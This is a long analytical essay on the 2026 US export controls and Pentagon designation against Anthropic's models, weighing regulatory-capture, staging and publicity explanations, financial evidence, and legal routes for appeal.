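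Stigler's theory became very influential, but it made capture too easy to allege. A later assessment in ProMarket, an online publication from the University of Chicago, cites his famous line about regulation as the clearest case of his overclaiming. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed a stricter definition, which Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, quotes in full. It gives an accuser three things to establish:

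- what the public interest requires
- that regulation has moved away from it, "consistently or repeatedly", towards the interests of the regulated industry
- that this happened "by the intent and action of the industry itself"

The first step is hard because people disagree about the public interest. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket looking for it in the statutes Congress has passed. Engstrom (2013) points out that the second step requires judging what regulation would have looked like without the industry's influence. The third step requires more than showing that the industry got what it wanted. Carpenter and Moss (2013) note in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that this can happen because the industry's interests and the public's coincide, or because officials had good reasons to give some companies more weight.

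According to Wallach, Carpenter and Moss admit in a footnote that probably no case meets their definition of regulatory capture without controversy. One disputed case is the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Investigators documented bribery and excessive gifts at the agency. Yet one contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book argues that it favoured drilling because the public broadly supported more energy production, not because the industry had captured it. An agency can therefore have corrupt officials even if corruption did not shape its policy.

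The June controls do not fit the definition well. They lasted eighteen days, so they can hardly count as a consistent shift, and they hurt a leading company in the industry. A theory that Anthropic's rivals had captured the Commerce Department would need evidence that the rivals had asked for the controls and that officials would not have imposed them otherwise.

The framework of August 2026 is a more plausible candidate, because the largest developers commented on a draft and the government kept the result from the public. But it reportedly exempts open models, which are a cheap alternative to the products that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell. If those companies had written the rules to suit themselves, they would probably have applied them to their cheaper competitors.

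### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears for the future of AI, Sacks accused the company on X of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He pointed out that the company had supported SB 53, a California transparency law for frontier developers that exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He also said Anthropic would prefer a single national standard.

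Masnick (2026) shares Sacks's suspicion. He strongly criticised the June shutdown, but he also accused Anthropic of asking the government for a "regulatory moat", days after Amodei published proposals for regulating frontier models. A large company has sought regulation of its own product before. Philip Morris lobbied hard in the 2000s for federal regulation of tobacco, and Wallach thinks it is easy to tell a story in which the company wanted to keep out new competitors.

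The record supports part of the charge, since Anthropic has lobbied for regulation and spent money to elect candidates who support it. The evidence that regulation has shifted away from the public interest is much weaker. If California's law reduces the danger from frontier models at a reasonable cost, it serves the public even if Anthropic also benefits. Sacks would have to show that the law fails to do this, and Wallach observes that accusations of capture often let the accuser skip this step.

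There is also no good evidence that Anthropic wanted to protect itself from competition. A company with that aim would be unlikely to support an exemption for small developers, since they are the competitors it would want to keep out. Anthropic could still have had a subtler motive, because it already employed many safety researchers and could probably meet the law's requirements more cheaply than a large rival that had neglected safety research. Sincere concern and commercial advantage would lead the company to support much the same laws, as in Yandle's story.

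The June letter is better evidence against successful capture, at least at the federal level, because a captured agency would probably not have shut down the company's best products. The letter doesn't show whether Anthropic was attempting capture.

Those who make this accusation often have something at stake as well. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of rulemaking at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups were more likely to call a rule captured when they had not got their way. Sacks opposed the state laws in question and had investments in the industry they regulated. This is a reason to check his claim carefully, but it does not refute it.

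### Amazon's conflicting interests

When Amazon's researchers reported the jailbreak, Amazon had several interests in Anthropic. It had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by late 2024, and its stake had since grown to tens of billions of dollars. It supplied much of Anthropic's computing power and sold access to Claude through its cloud service. But it also made its own models, called Nova, and in February 2026 it had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

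A shutdown of Fable 5 would hurt Amazon as an investor in Anthropic and as its supplier, but might help it as a competitor and as an investor in OpenAI. Amazon probably had more to lose than to gain. Nova was not a close substitute for Fable 5, and lasting damage to Anthropic could have cost Amazon far more than a few weeks of extra sales would bring. Amazon also sells cloud services to the government, which gave it a reason to speak up about a possible security problem.

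Amazon's reported conduct is better evidence of its motives than its interests are. If the accounts from people close to Amazon are right, the company told Anthropic about the flaw promptly, and Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about all frontier models. A company trying to damage Anthropic would have had little reason to warn it, or to draw attention to OpenAI's models as well. This evidence would be stronger if it came from the officials who heard the calls.

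The five or more other companies that called officials that evening may matter more, because much less is known about them. If they were customers worried about their own security, their calls support the safety explanation. If some were direct competitors who asked for Fable 5 to be taken off the market, their calls would be evidence of the kind of action Carpenter and Moss's test requires.

A self-interested tip can be true, and officials can act on it for good reasons. Competition authorities regularly investigate complaints from a company's rivals. Amazon's motives would be evidence of the government's motives only if officials knew the warning was exaggerated or acted on it because of who made it.

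### Which records would count most

Public disclosures are the easiest place to start. Senior officials must report trades above $1,000 in individual shares within 45 days, so anyone can check whether an official bought shares in a listed rival or partner shortly before 12 June. Super PACs must name their donors, but nonprofit groups such as Public First Action usually do not have to. Lobbying reports list the agencies a company contacted and the subjects it raised, but not what it asked for. These records can show an opportunity or a conflict of interest, but they rarely show that favours were exchanged.

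Calendars and phone logs would show who spoke to Lutnick, Bessent and their staff before the letter, and in what order. They could rule out some theories about who prompted the decision, but they cannot show what anyone said.

Messages written before the decision would be far more valuable. A text in which an official linked the restriction to a donation or a share sale would be nearly conclusive evidence of favouritism. An exchange in which officials discussed restricting a major donor's model on the same grounds would be similarly strong evidence against it. Messages between officials are better evidence than messages to the company, because officials have less reason to choose their words for an outside reader.

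An inspector general can obtain such messages from inside an agency, interview the staff and compare what they say, but may still not find an answer. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, quotes a review of the tariff exemption programme that found USTR "did not fully document its procedures for internal decision-making". The investigator's independence also matters, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

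Officials who testify under oath can be punished for lying and are committed to one version of events. Emil Michael's sworn declarations in the Pentagon case let the judge see that his account of the risk had changed within a week, though they did not establish his motive. The accounts of the officials who decided on the June controls have not yet been tested under oath. The most useful questions for them would be narrow: who first proposed a licence requirement, which companies had asked for action against Fable 5, and whether anyone had mentioned donations, investments or a competitor's plans before Lutnick signed.

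## Publicity and who benefited from it

A company can gain from a restriction without paying or lobbying anyone. When officials call a product too dangerous for foreigners to use, they also advertise how powerful it is. Several observers suspected that the restrictions on Anthropic were meant to generate publicity, though they disagreed about who wanted it.

### Four versions of the explanation

In the boldest version, the company and the government staged the action together. The reader who called the June controls "IPO theater" in a comment under Marcus's post meant this. The reader gave no evidence but predicted that once the government lifted the ban, "every enterprise in America will want to use it", and Anthropic would then sell shares to the public.

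The company may instead have provoked the action without officials realizing they were helping it. Emil Michael came close to making this charge when he wrote in his risk memo that Anthropic was using the contract talks for publicity.

Officials may instead have acted because they believed Anthropic's warnings. The company had been saying since April that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release. Nobody is seeking publicity in this account, so it is compatible with the safety explanation.

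Finally, officials may have wanted to look tough. Another anonymous reader under the same post guessed, again without evidence, that the controls were "strong action" to distract Trump's supporters from the war with Iran.

*Did Anthropic Ask For This?* (Gyges, 2026), published two days after the June letter, argued that Anthropic had asked for exactly this treatment. A few days before the letter, Amodei had published a policy essay saying that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks in one of four areas, including cybersecurity. In Gyges's line-by-line comparison of the essay with events, the government had blocked a model, Amazon had supplied the assessment, and the risk was cybersecurity. Amodei had also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which Gyges thought the courts already provided.

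The comparison is weakest on those last points. Amazon's conflicting interests make it a poor third party, and Congress has limited court review of export controls. More importantly, a restaurant owner who campaigns for hygiene inspections has not asked an official to close the restaurant without inspecting it. Gyges also suspected that Anthropic had mostly imagined such rules applying to open-source projects, academics and smaller companies. If so, Anthropic did not expect the June action and can hardly have provoked it on purpose.

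The four versions lead us to expect different things:

| Version | Contact beforehand | Cost to the company | How the restriction ends | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged together | Private agreement on the action and its end | Small, or repaid later | Quickly, at a convenient time | Neither side goes to court |
| Provoked by the company | The company turns down easy compromises | Real, but worth less than the attention | When the company chooses to give in | The company prolongs the dispute and uses it in marketing |
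| Caused by the company's warnings | The company briefs officials on the danger | Possibly large, and unwanted | When officials feel reassured | The company argues that its safeguards work |
| Officials wanted to look tough | Little or none | Large enough to make news | After a concession that officials can announce | Officials boast |

### How the versions fit the two cases

Staging fits the Pentagon dispute very badly. Anthropic filed two lawsuits, and one of the designations is still in force nine months later.

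Staging fits the June controls a little better, because they ended quickly and Anthropic never sued. On 18 June the forecasting company FutureSearch expected Fable 5 to return around 22 July, with an 80% range from late June to the end of January. It returned on 1 July, somewhat early but within that range. A successful technical fix would explain this equally well. Staging would also require either that Amazon was in on the plan or that its call happened to come at a very convenient moment.

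The share sale makes staging the June controls even riskier. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, describes the prospectus, in which Anthropic told investors about both disputes and warned that similar actions could do "significant reputational harm". If executives had arranged the controls, this account would be badly misleading, and they could face prosecution for securities fraud.

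Anthropic's reported refusal to withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June gives some support to the view that it provoked the dispute. But the company obeyed the order within hours, and that weekend it sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the controls, as Fortune (2026) reported. A company that wanted a long public fight would have had less reason to try to end it. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic offered to help with a change of supplier, which would have let both sides end the matter quietly.

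The idea that Anthropic's warnings led officials to act fits the events of June well, since an official named Mythos as the threshold for a national security threat, but it doesn't fit those of February, because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for more purposes.

A wish to look tough is a more plausible motive for the February action than for the June controls, given the posts by Trump and Hegseth. Lutnick wrote privately, and Anthropic made his letter public. An official who wanted publicity would probably have announced it himself. Hegseth used the news two days later, posting that the Pentagon had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever" and that every day proved it right. His post is good evidence that he was pleased with the June controls, but another department had imposed them.

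### Claude's popularity after the February dispute

Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States on Saturday 28 February, the day after Trump and Hegseth's posts, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Anthropic said the following Monday was its largest single day of sign-ups, Munene reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Hits No. 1 in App Stores*.

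Most of the climb, however, came before the ban. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* (2026) cites figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that put Claude 131st at the end of January, in the top 20 for much of February, and sixth in the middle of that month's final week. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) dates the rise from Anthropic's Super Bowl adverts, which mocked OpenAI for putting adverts in ChatGPT.

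The dispute may well explain the last few places, but other things happened that weekend too. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban, and angry users organised a "Cancel ChatGPT" campaign. On the Friday, Anthropic also released a feature that made it easier to import chat history from another chatbot, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2.

OpenAI, which the Pentagon had favoured, lost first place to Anthropic, which it had punished. Anyone who infers intent from benefit would have to conclude that the Pentagon was trying to help Anthropic at OpenAI's expense.

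### What Anthropic told the court it could lose

Free downloads bring in little money compared with business customers, and some of those were backing away. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarises the declarations that executives filed in March:

| Business affected | Amount | What executives said |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year | They expected to lose it immediately |
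| All public-sector business | More than $500 million a year | It could shrink substantially or disappear |
| A partner's project for the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100 million in expected revenue | The partner had switched to a rival model |
| Talks with financial institutions | About $180 million combined | The dispute had disrupted them |
| One other contract | $15 million | The customer had paused it |
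| A financial technology customer | $10 million, cut to $5 million | The customer did not want to commit more |
| The whole company in 2026 | Several billion dollars | The government's actions could reduce revenue by this much |

The last four items had already gone wrong by then and add up to roughly $300 million, though some of that was only delayed. The billions were a projection. Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it needed to show serious harm to get an emergency injunction, though the executives were writing under oath. The US District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures on 26 March, which limited the damage before anyone could test the projection.

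A company that depended on investors would also be taking an enormous risk if it staged an attack on its own reputation. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* quotes Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, as saying that the company had earned just over $5 billion in its history and raised more than $60 billion from outside. Rao wrote that the Pentagon had contacted several companies in one major investor's portfolio to ask about their use of Claude.

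*Navigating Challenges* (Miller, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in early 2026. In late May they valued it at about $965 billion. Particle News reported that the company's annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion to $47 billion over roughly the same period, so the valuation fell from about 27 times revenue to about 21 times. Someone who thinks the dispute was good publicity could cite the higher valuation, and someone who thinks it did serious harm could cite the lower multiple. But neither comparison separates the effect of the dispute from that of Anthropic's rapid growth, and investors usually pay a lower multiple as a company gets bigger.

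### The June controls and the share sale

On 1 June, eleven days before the controls, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. Semafor pointed out that it is hard to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion while a key product is off the market.

The nearest thing to a market price for Anthropic that weekend was a contract on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid that let traders bet on the company's future value. It fell 3.7% to about $1,627 on the news, according to FeedBagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. It had traded above $1,800 just after Fable 5 came out, so most of the drop from its peak seems to have happened before the order. Traders had about $8.6 million in open bets on it, which is tiny for a company of this size.

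FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gives one forecaster's estimates before and after the order. By these estimates, the controls increased Anthropic's risk and brought it no gain. The central estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days after listing rose slightly, from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion, but the forecaster credited this to SpaceX's successful share sale. The pessimistic estimate fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, and the chance of a listing before 21 May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. The pessimistic estimate recovered to around $720 billion after the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

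The anonymous reader correctly predicted that Anthropic would go public after the ban ended. But the forecaster had thought this very likely before the ban, so it is almost no evidence of staging. The reader also predicted a rush of business customers. The closest public measure of this is Anthropic's revenue for July to September, the first quarter after Fable 5 returned. Revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered disappointing by the company's standards. He blamed complaints about Fable's data retention, unpopular Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI and perhaps a seasonal dip. The total could include extra demand from the ban, but evidently not enough to outweigh these problems.

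CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic began trading on 19 November after raising a record $81.3 billion. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares closed their first day just above $97, 17% over the offer price. At that price, the company was worth more than $1.3 trillion. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, contrasts this with earlier hopes of $2 trillion and mentions the scandal at Nvidia as one reason for investors' caution. Because there were five months of other news between June and the first day of trading, we can infer very little about June from the share price.

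A search for beneficiaries can mislead, as Amazon's case shows. Amazon reported a gain of $50.5 billion on its Anthropic shares for the second quarter, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Amazon's phone call led to the controls, which the government imposed that quarter, but the May funding round, also in that quarter, is a far more likely source of the gain.

### Event studies

Economists have a standard way to estimate what a single announcement does to a company's value. An **event study** compares the company's actual return, meaning the percentage change in its share price, with the return one would have expected that day without the news:

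abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

R is the return on the company's shares and Rₘ is the return on the whole market. An analyst estimates α and β from an earlier period, often a hundred or more trading days. β measures how strongly the shares usually move with the market, and α is their average return on a day when the market is flat.

Suppose a company's shares fall 6% on the day the government restricts its product, while the market falls 2%. If α is zero and β is 1.5, the expected return was −3%, so the abnormal return is also −3%. If the shares' unexplained daily moves normally have a standard deviation of 2%, the abnormal fall is only 1.5 standard deviations, and most researchers would want about two before ruling out chance.

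The method needs a share price, a surprise at a known time, and no other important news. Anthropic had no public share price in February or June, and investors valued it only at funding rounds, which were months apart. An analyst could study Anthropic's listed investors instead, but the effect would be too small to detect. If a $100 billion stake lost a tenth of its value, a shareholder worth $2 trillion would lose only 0.5%, which is an ordinary daily movement.

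The timing makes the market's reaction harder to interpret. Lutnick's letter arrived after the stock market closed on a Friday, the day SpaceX's shares began trading. By Monday, investors were reacting to both events and to a weekend of rumours about how long the controls would last.

The next restriction will be easier to study because Anthropic's shares now trade every day. But when Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission might open a formal investigation, there were only ten trading days of data for estimating α and β.

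An event study also measures effects and cannot identify motives. If Anthropic's shares had risen on 12 June, it might have been because traders thought the ban was good advertising, or because they had expected something worse than the ban.

### GPT-2 and Italy's ChatGPT ban

Long before 2026, people accused AI companies of using warnings about danger as publicity. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version. It said people might misuse the full model, for example to mass-produce fake news. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get press coverage. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer science graduates from Brown University had published their own model of the same size,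 which they said cost about $50,000 in computing.

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were OpenAI's research director and policy director at the time, so they knew from experience that a warning attracts attention. This makes deliberate hype by Anthropic somewhat more plausible, but people who sincerely expected language models to become dangerous would have acted the same way in 2019. The comparison with June is also inexact, because OpenAI was not selling GPT-2 and could end the delay whenever it liked, so it gave up little for the publicity. Anthropic lost a product that customers were paying for and needed the government's permission to bring it back.

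On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Internet data suggested that Italians had quickly started using tools to get around the block. In a later study of more than 36,000 programmers, the same economists found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better work, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

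The other countries showed what would probably have happened in Italy without the ban. No such comparison is possible for Fable 5, because Anthropic switched it off everywhere. A researcher could compare its users with customers who had stayed on older models, but people who adopt a new model within three days are unusual. The February dispute would allow a better comparison, between Claude's downloads in countries where the Pentagon story got a lot of coverage and its downloads in countries where it got little.

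The Italian workarounds also suggest that a ban can reveal how much people already want a product, and that it doesn't have to be staged to do so.

### Warnings that are both sincere and profitable

A warning can be true, sincere and good for sales. "This model can break into almost anything" is a reason for caution, but also a reason for a bank's security team to want the model. So the useful evidence is what a company does when caution and sales conflict.

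Anthropic kept the first Mythos model off general sale for two months, but this may not have been a sacrifice. Particle News reported that demand had strained the company's supply of computing power, so it may not have had the capacity to sell an expensive model widely anyway. The prospectus is more informative. Mowshowitz, who read it closely, thought Anthropic was playing down the dangers of AI and trying to sound like a normal company. If executives saw their warnings mainly as a sales pitch, they would have had good reason to emphasise them when selling $81 billion of shares. They seem to have thought that talk of danger would put investors off, though it might still appeal to customers or to the engineers they wanted to hire.

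### Evidence that would prove staging

Messages from before 12 June would settle the question if they showed officials and Anthropic's executives agreeing on the restriction, or on when it would end. A record of officials promising the company something in return would be nearly as conclusive.

If Anthropic had drafted its 12 June statement a week early, that would be consistent with staging, but also with careful preparation, because the White House had reportedly been threatening export controls for a couple of weeks. An advertising campaign about the ban, booked before the letter arrived, would be harder to explain innocently.

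Private messages could also be evidence against staging. If executives were asking one another on the afternoon of 12 June what the government wanted, and officials were complaining among themselves that Anthropic would not cooperate, a secret agreement between the two sides would be very unlikely. Nobody has published such messages, and no court or inspector general is known to have searched for them.

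## Appeal routes and how restrictions end

Courts can order officials to hand over private messages, but only if somebody brings a case. The prospect of a case also makes officials more likely to check their facts and choose a measure they can defend, because acting on a grudge or a rumour is riskier when a judge may read their reasons.

The deterrent effect of appeals is hard to observe, because we rarely hear about restrictions that officials decide against. The possibility of an appeal also gives officials who still want to punish a company more reason to write a convincing justification. A well-argued order under a law that allows appeals is therefore only modest evidence of good faith.

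The documents disclosed in an appeal are usually more informative. In January 2021 the Pentagon put the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi on a list of companies it linked to China's military, which restricted American investment in them. Xiaomi sued, and the Pentagon had to show the court its reasons, which were mainly Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and an award that a Chinese ministry had given the company's founder. The judge suspended the listing in March, and the Pentagon dropped it in May. The documents showed that the Pentagon's case was weak, but they didn't show that anyone had a grudge against Xiaomi.

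Anthropic's lawsuits over the Pentagon designation also made public Michael's risk memo and his "very close" email. No court obtained such documents about the June export controls, so outsiders have had to rely mostly on leaked letters, press reports and Kessler's testimony.

### What a developer can do about an is-informed letter

A developer that receives an is-informed letter can apply for the licence it now needs. BIS normally consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy about an application, so the Pentagon could have had a say in Anthropic's application while the two were in court. The government has 90 days to decide or refer the matter to the president. If BIS intends to refuse, it must tell the applicant the legal basis and, as far as national security allows, the specific considerations behind the refusal. The applicant then has 20 days to reply.

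An application could therefore have given Anthropic a fuller explanation than Lutnick's letter did. But the process suits a company that wants to ship a machine to a known customer. Anthropic would have needed permission to serve foreign users worldwide, and the answer could have taken five times as long as the controls lasted.

A developer can also ask the department to reconsider. Under BIS's rules, such appeals go to the under secretary who runs the bureau, and his decision is final. In June the under secretary was Kessler, who would have been reviewing a letter signed by his own boss. An appeal doesn't suspend the order unless the under secretary agrees.

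Anthropic mentions neither a licence application nor a formal appeal in its account of the eighteen days.

### How far Congress has limited lawsuits

The third option is to sue. People who think a federal agency has treated them unfairly usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge cancel a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The judge checks whether the evidence in the agency's record supports the decision.

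Congress removed most of this protection from export controls. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts the department's functions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public notice, formal hearings and judicial review. A developer therefore cannot win simply by showing that officials had poor evidence or ignored a better option.

Congress made an exception for civil fines, which the department can impose only after a formal hearing. Anthropic could have got a hearing by defying the order and waiting for a fine, but it would also have risked criminal prosecution. The exemption doesn't cover the Freedom of Information Act (section 552 of title 5), so anyone can still request records about the June decision, though officials can withhold classified material and much of their internal discussion.

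Courts can still hear claims that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them, but these claims rarely succeed. In *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022), the delivery company argued that the department could not punish a carrier for unknowingly helping an illegal export. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim. The court required a plain violation of a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, so a doubtful or novel reading of the law is not enough.

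The June order had several possible weaknesses of this kind. One is the dispute over whether remote access is an export. Another is an exception in the regulations for widely disseminated software, which Harvard Law Review calls "a plausible out" for Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026) called the order a "standardless export letter" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, but he still considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. If legal scholars can reasonably disagree about an order, a court may well decide that officials did not plainly break the law.

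Constitutional claims also remain available. In Webster v. Doe (1988), the Supreme Court held that Congress must speak very clearly if it wants to prevent courts from hearing them. Section 4821 does not mention the Constitution, so Anthropic could probably have claimed that the government retaliated against it for its speech or denied it due process (the right to fair procedure).

A due process claim can force officials to share evidence even when a court cannot review their conclusion. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. Congress had barred courts from reviewing such a decision, but the D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it reply. A similar ruling for Anthropic might have revealed whether any technical evaluation existed on 12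 June.

A retaliation claim would have been a better way to find the motive, because the court would have had to ask why officials acted. But Anthropic would first have needed some evidence that they acted because of its speech, and Lutnick's letter contained no hostile remarks like those in the Pentagon's documents.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

The known legal challenge to the June controls came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and depended on Anthropic's models. Its developers included Canadians working in Canada, who lost access along with everyone else. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order, and it planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. Its complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's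 *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and every other law that might support it. One of those laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, allows the president to restrict foreign transactions in an emergency but not to block "informational materials", which Legion said included Fable 5. Lutnick had not cited that act in his letter, so the argument would have mattered only if the government had later relied on it.

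Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, considers this Legion's most consequential argument. The doctrine would have allowed a judge to demand clearer authority from Congress without finding that the officials were dishonest.

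Legion dropped the case after the department lifted the controls. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. That was the plaintiff's view, and no judge ruled on the order.

Even if Legion had won, we might have learned little about the officials' motive. A customer can argue that officials lacked the power to cut off its supplier, but it is poorly placed to claim that they were punishing the supplier for its speech. A judge could have decided the main question by reading the statutes, without asking to see any messages.

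The controls ended a week after Legion sued, but the timing is weak evidence that officials wanted to avoid a ruling, because they had been negotiating with Anthropic since mid-June and a new classifier was ready. The government also cannot always end a case by withdrawing the order. In FBI v. Fikre (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his challenge to the No Fly List after he had been removed from it, because the government had not shown that it would never put him back. Legion might have tried a similar argument, but it was a small company that had its product back, so it had little reason to keep paying lawyers.

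Anthropic stayed out of the case. The company, when asked about it, repeated that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. It still needed a licence, so its decision not to sue is weak evidence that it accepted the order.

### Conditions for lifting the June controls

When an agency ends a restriction with a reasoned public decision, it states what the danger was, what has changed and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can then check whether the conditions fit the danger and whether other developers must meet them too. A private settlement can end a restriction much sooner and let officials back down without admitting a mistake. Anthropic's negotiation took eighteen days, while its court cases against the Pentagon are in their ninth month.

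Lutnick ended the June controls in two stages, both by letter. His letter of 26 June let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown, it also exempted foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but offered no exemption for Fable 5. Officials had evidently decided to accept some foreign nationals who worked for organisations the government trusted. That decision is more consistent with a fear that the model would reach hostile users than with Lutnick's original ban on every foreign person.

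His letter of 30 June withdrew the licence requirement for both models. He cited BIS's new assessment of the risk and a set of commitments by Anthropic. Cybersecurity News (2026) lists three:

- to detect and report security risks proactively
- to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models
- to disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos

The public knows these conditions from press reports, including DW's summary of a letter seen by Reuters, and from a list Anthropic published. Lutnick gave a much vaguer explanation on X, writing that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

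The two lists only partly overlap. Anthropic offered early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, which is narrower than a promise about all current and future models. It also promised to show officials its reports on malicious activity before publishing them, and to help develop a voluntary industry-wide standard. Anthropic described its list as a deeper collaboration with the government, while Lutnick treated the commitments as a reason to lift the controls.

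If the commitments were conditions, the department could treat a breach as grounds for restoring the licence requirement, whereas Anthropic could in principle withdraw voluntary commitments. The published accounts leave out how long the commitments last, who decides whether Anthropic has kept them, and whether OpenAI had to make the same ones.

The promise about future models also goes well beyond the flaw Amazon found. A public decision could have explained which danger each commitment addressed.

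Others affected by the controls had no clear way to take part in the negotiations. Britain's AISI lost access to the models while it was testing them, according to The Next Web. After weeks of talks, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House.

### Proposals to protect developers from favouritism

In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that any government power to block models should come with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Gyges replied that the courts already provide such protections, but section 4821 weakens that reply for export controls.

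Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) describes possible protections. An agency would have to ask a court to impose a remedy, and could do so only for listed violations, such as a missing safety report or an independent evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. A developer could challenge a remedy in an expedited court case.

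Under these rules, Amazon would not have qualified as an evaluator in the June dispute, because evaluators could have no financial interest in the developer. Officials could have treated its report as a lead but not as grounds for a block. However, Anthropic presented the protections as options that lawmakers could "mix and match", so Congress could adopt the power to block models without the protections.

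Anthropic took a firmer position in a draft bill that Politico obtained in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) gives the thresholds as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

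Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports the harsher criticism that it let technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts". Amazon's findings, as Anthropic and Moussouris describe them, would almost certainly not have met the draft's test. Chinese access to Mythos 5 might have met it, depending on what a judge counted as imminent. Anthropic had recently lost its two best models for eighteen days, so it had an obvious interest in making the test this hard to meet.

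In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed more oversight of developers, who would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects such legislation to have a better chance when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist.

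Other critics think these proposals give the government too much power. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and Axios reported that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". After the June shutdown, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, asked whether officials now had a "kill-switch" to use whenever anyone reported a vulnerability. A fair procedure would only partly address their worry, because the power would still exist when a less scrupulous official took over.

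Rasser proposes a separate review agency whose leaders serve fixed terms. The agency would have to make written findings, get independent confirmation of the danger and choose a proportionate remedy. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while an acute threat could justify an emergency order.

| Proposal | Abuse it would probably expose | Abuse it could miss |
|---|---|---|
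| Anthropic's framework, June | A block without a listed violation, or a harsher standard for one of two equally capable models | Choosing to investigate a disliked company first |
| Rasser's agency, July | An order based on a rival's unconfirmed claim | A private settlement before the written findings are due |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | An exaggerated claim of imminent catastrophe | Informal pressure that never reaches a court |
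| Amodei's outline, November | False claims about what a model can do | Officials' private reasons for acting on true claims |

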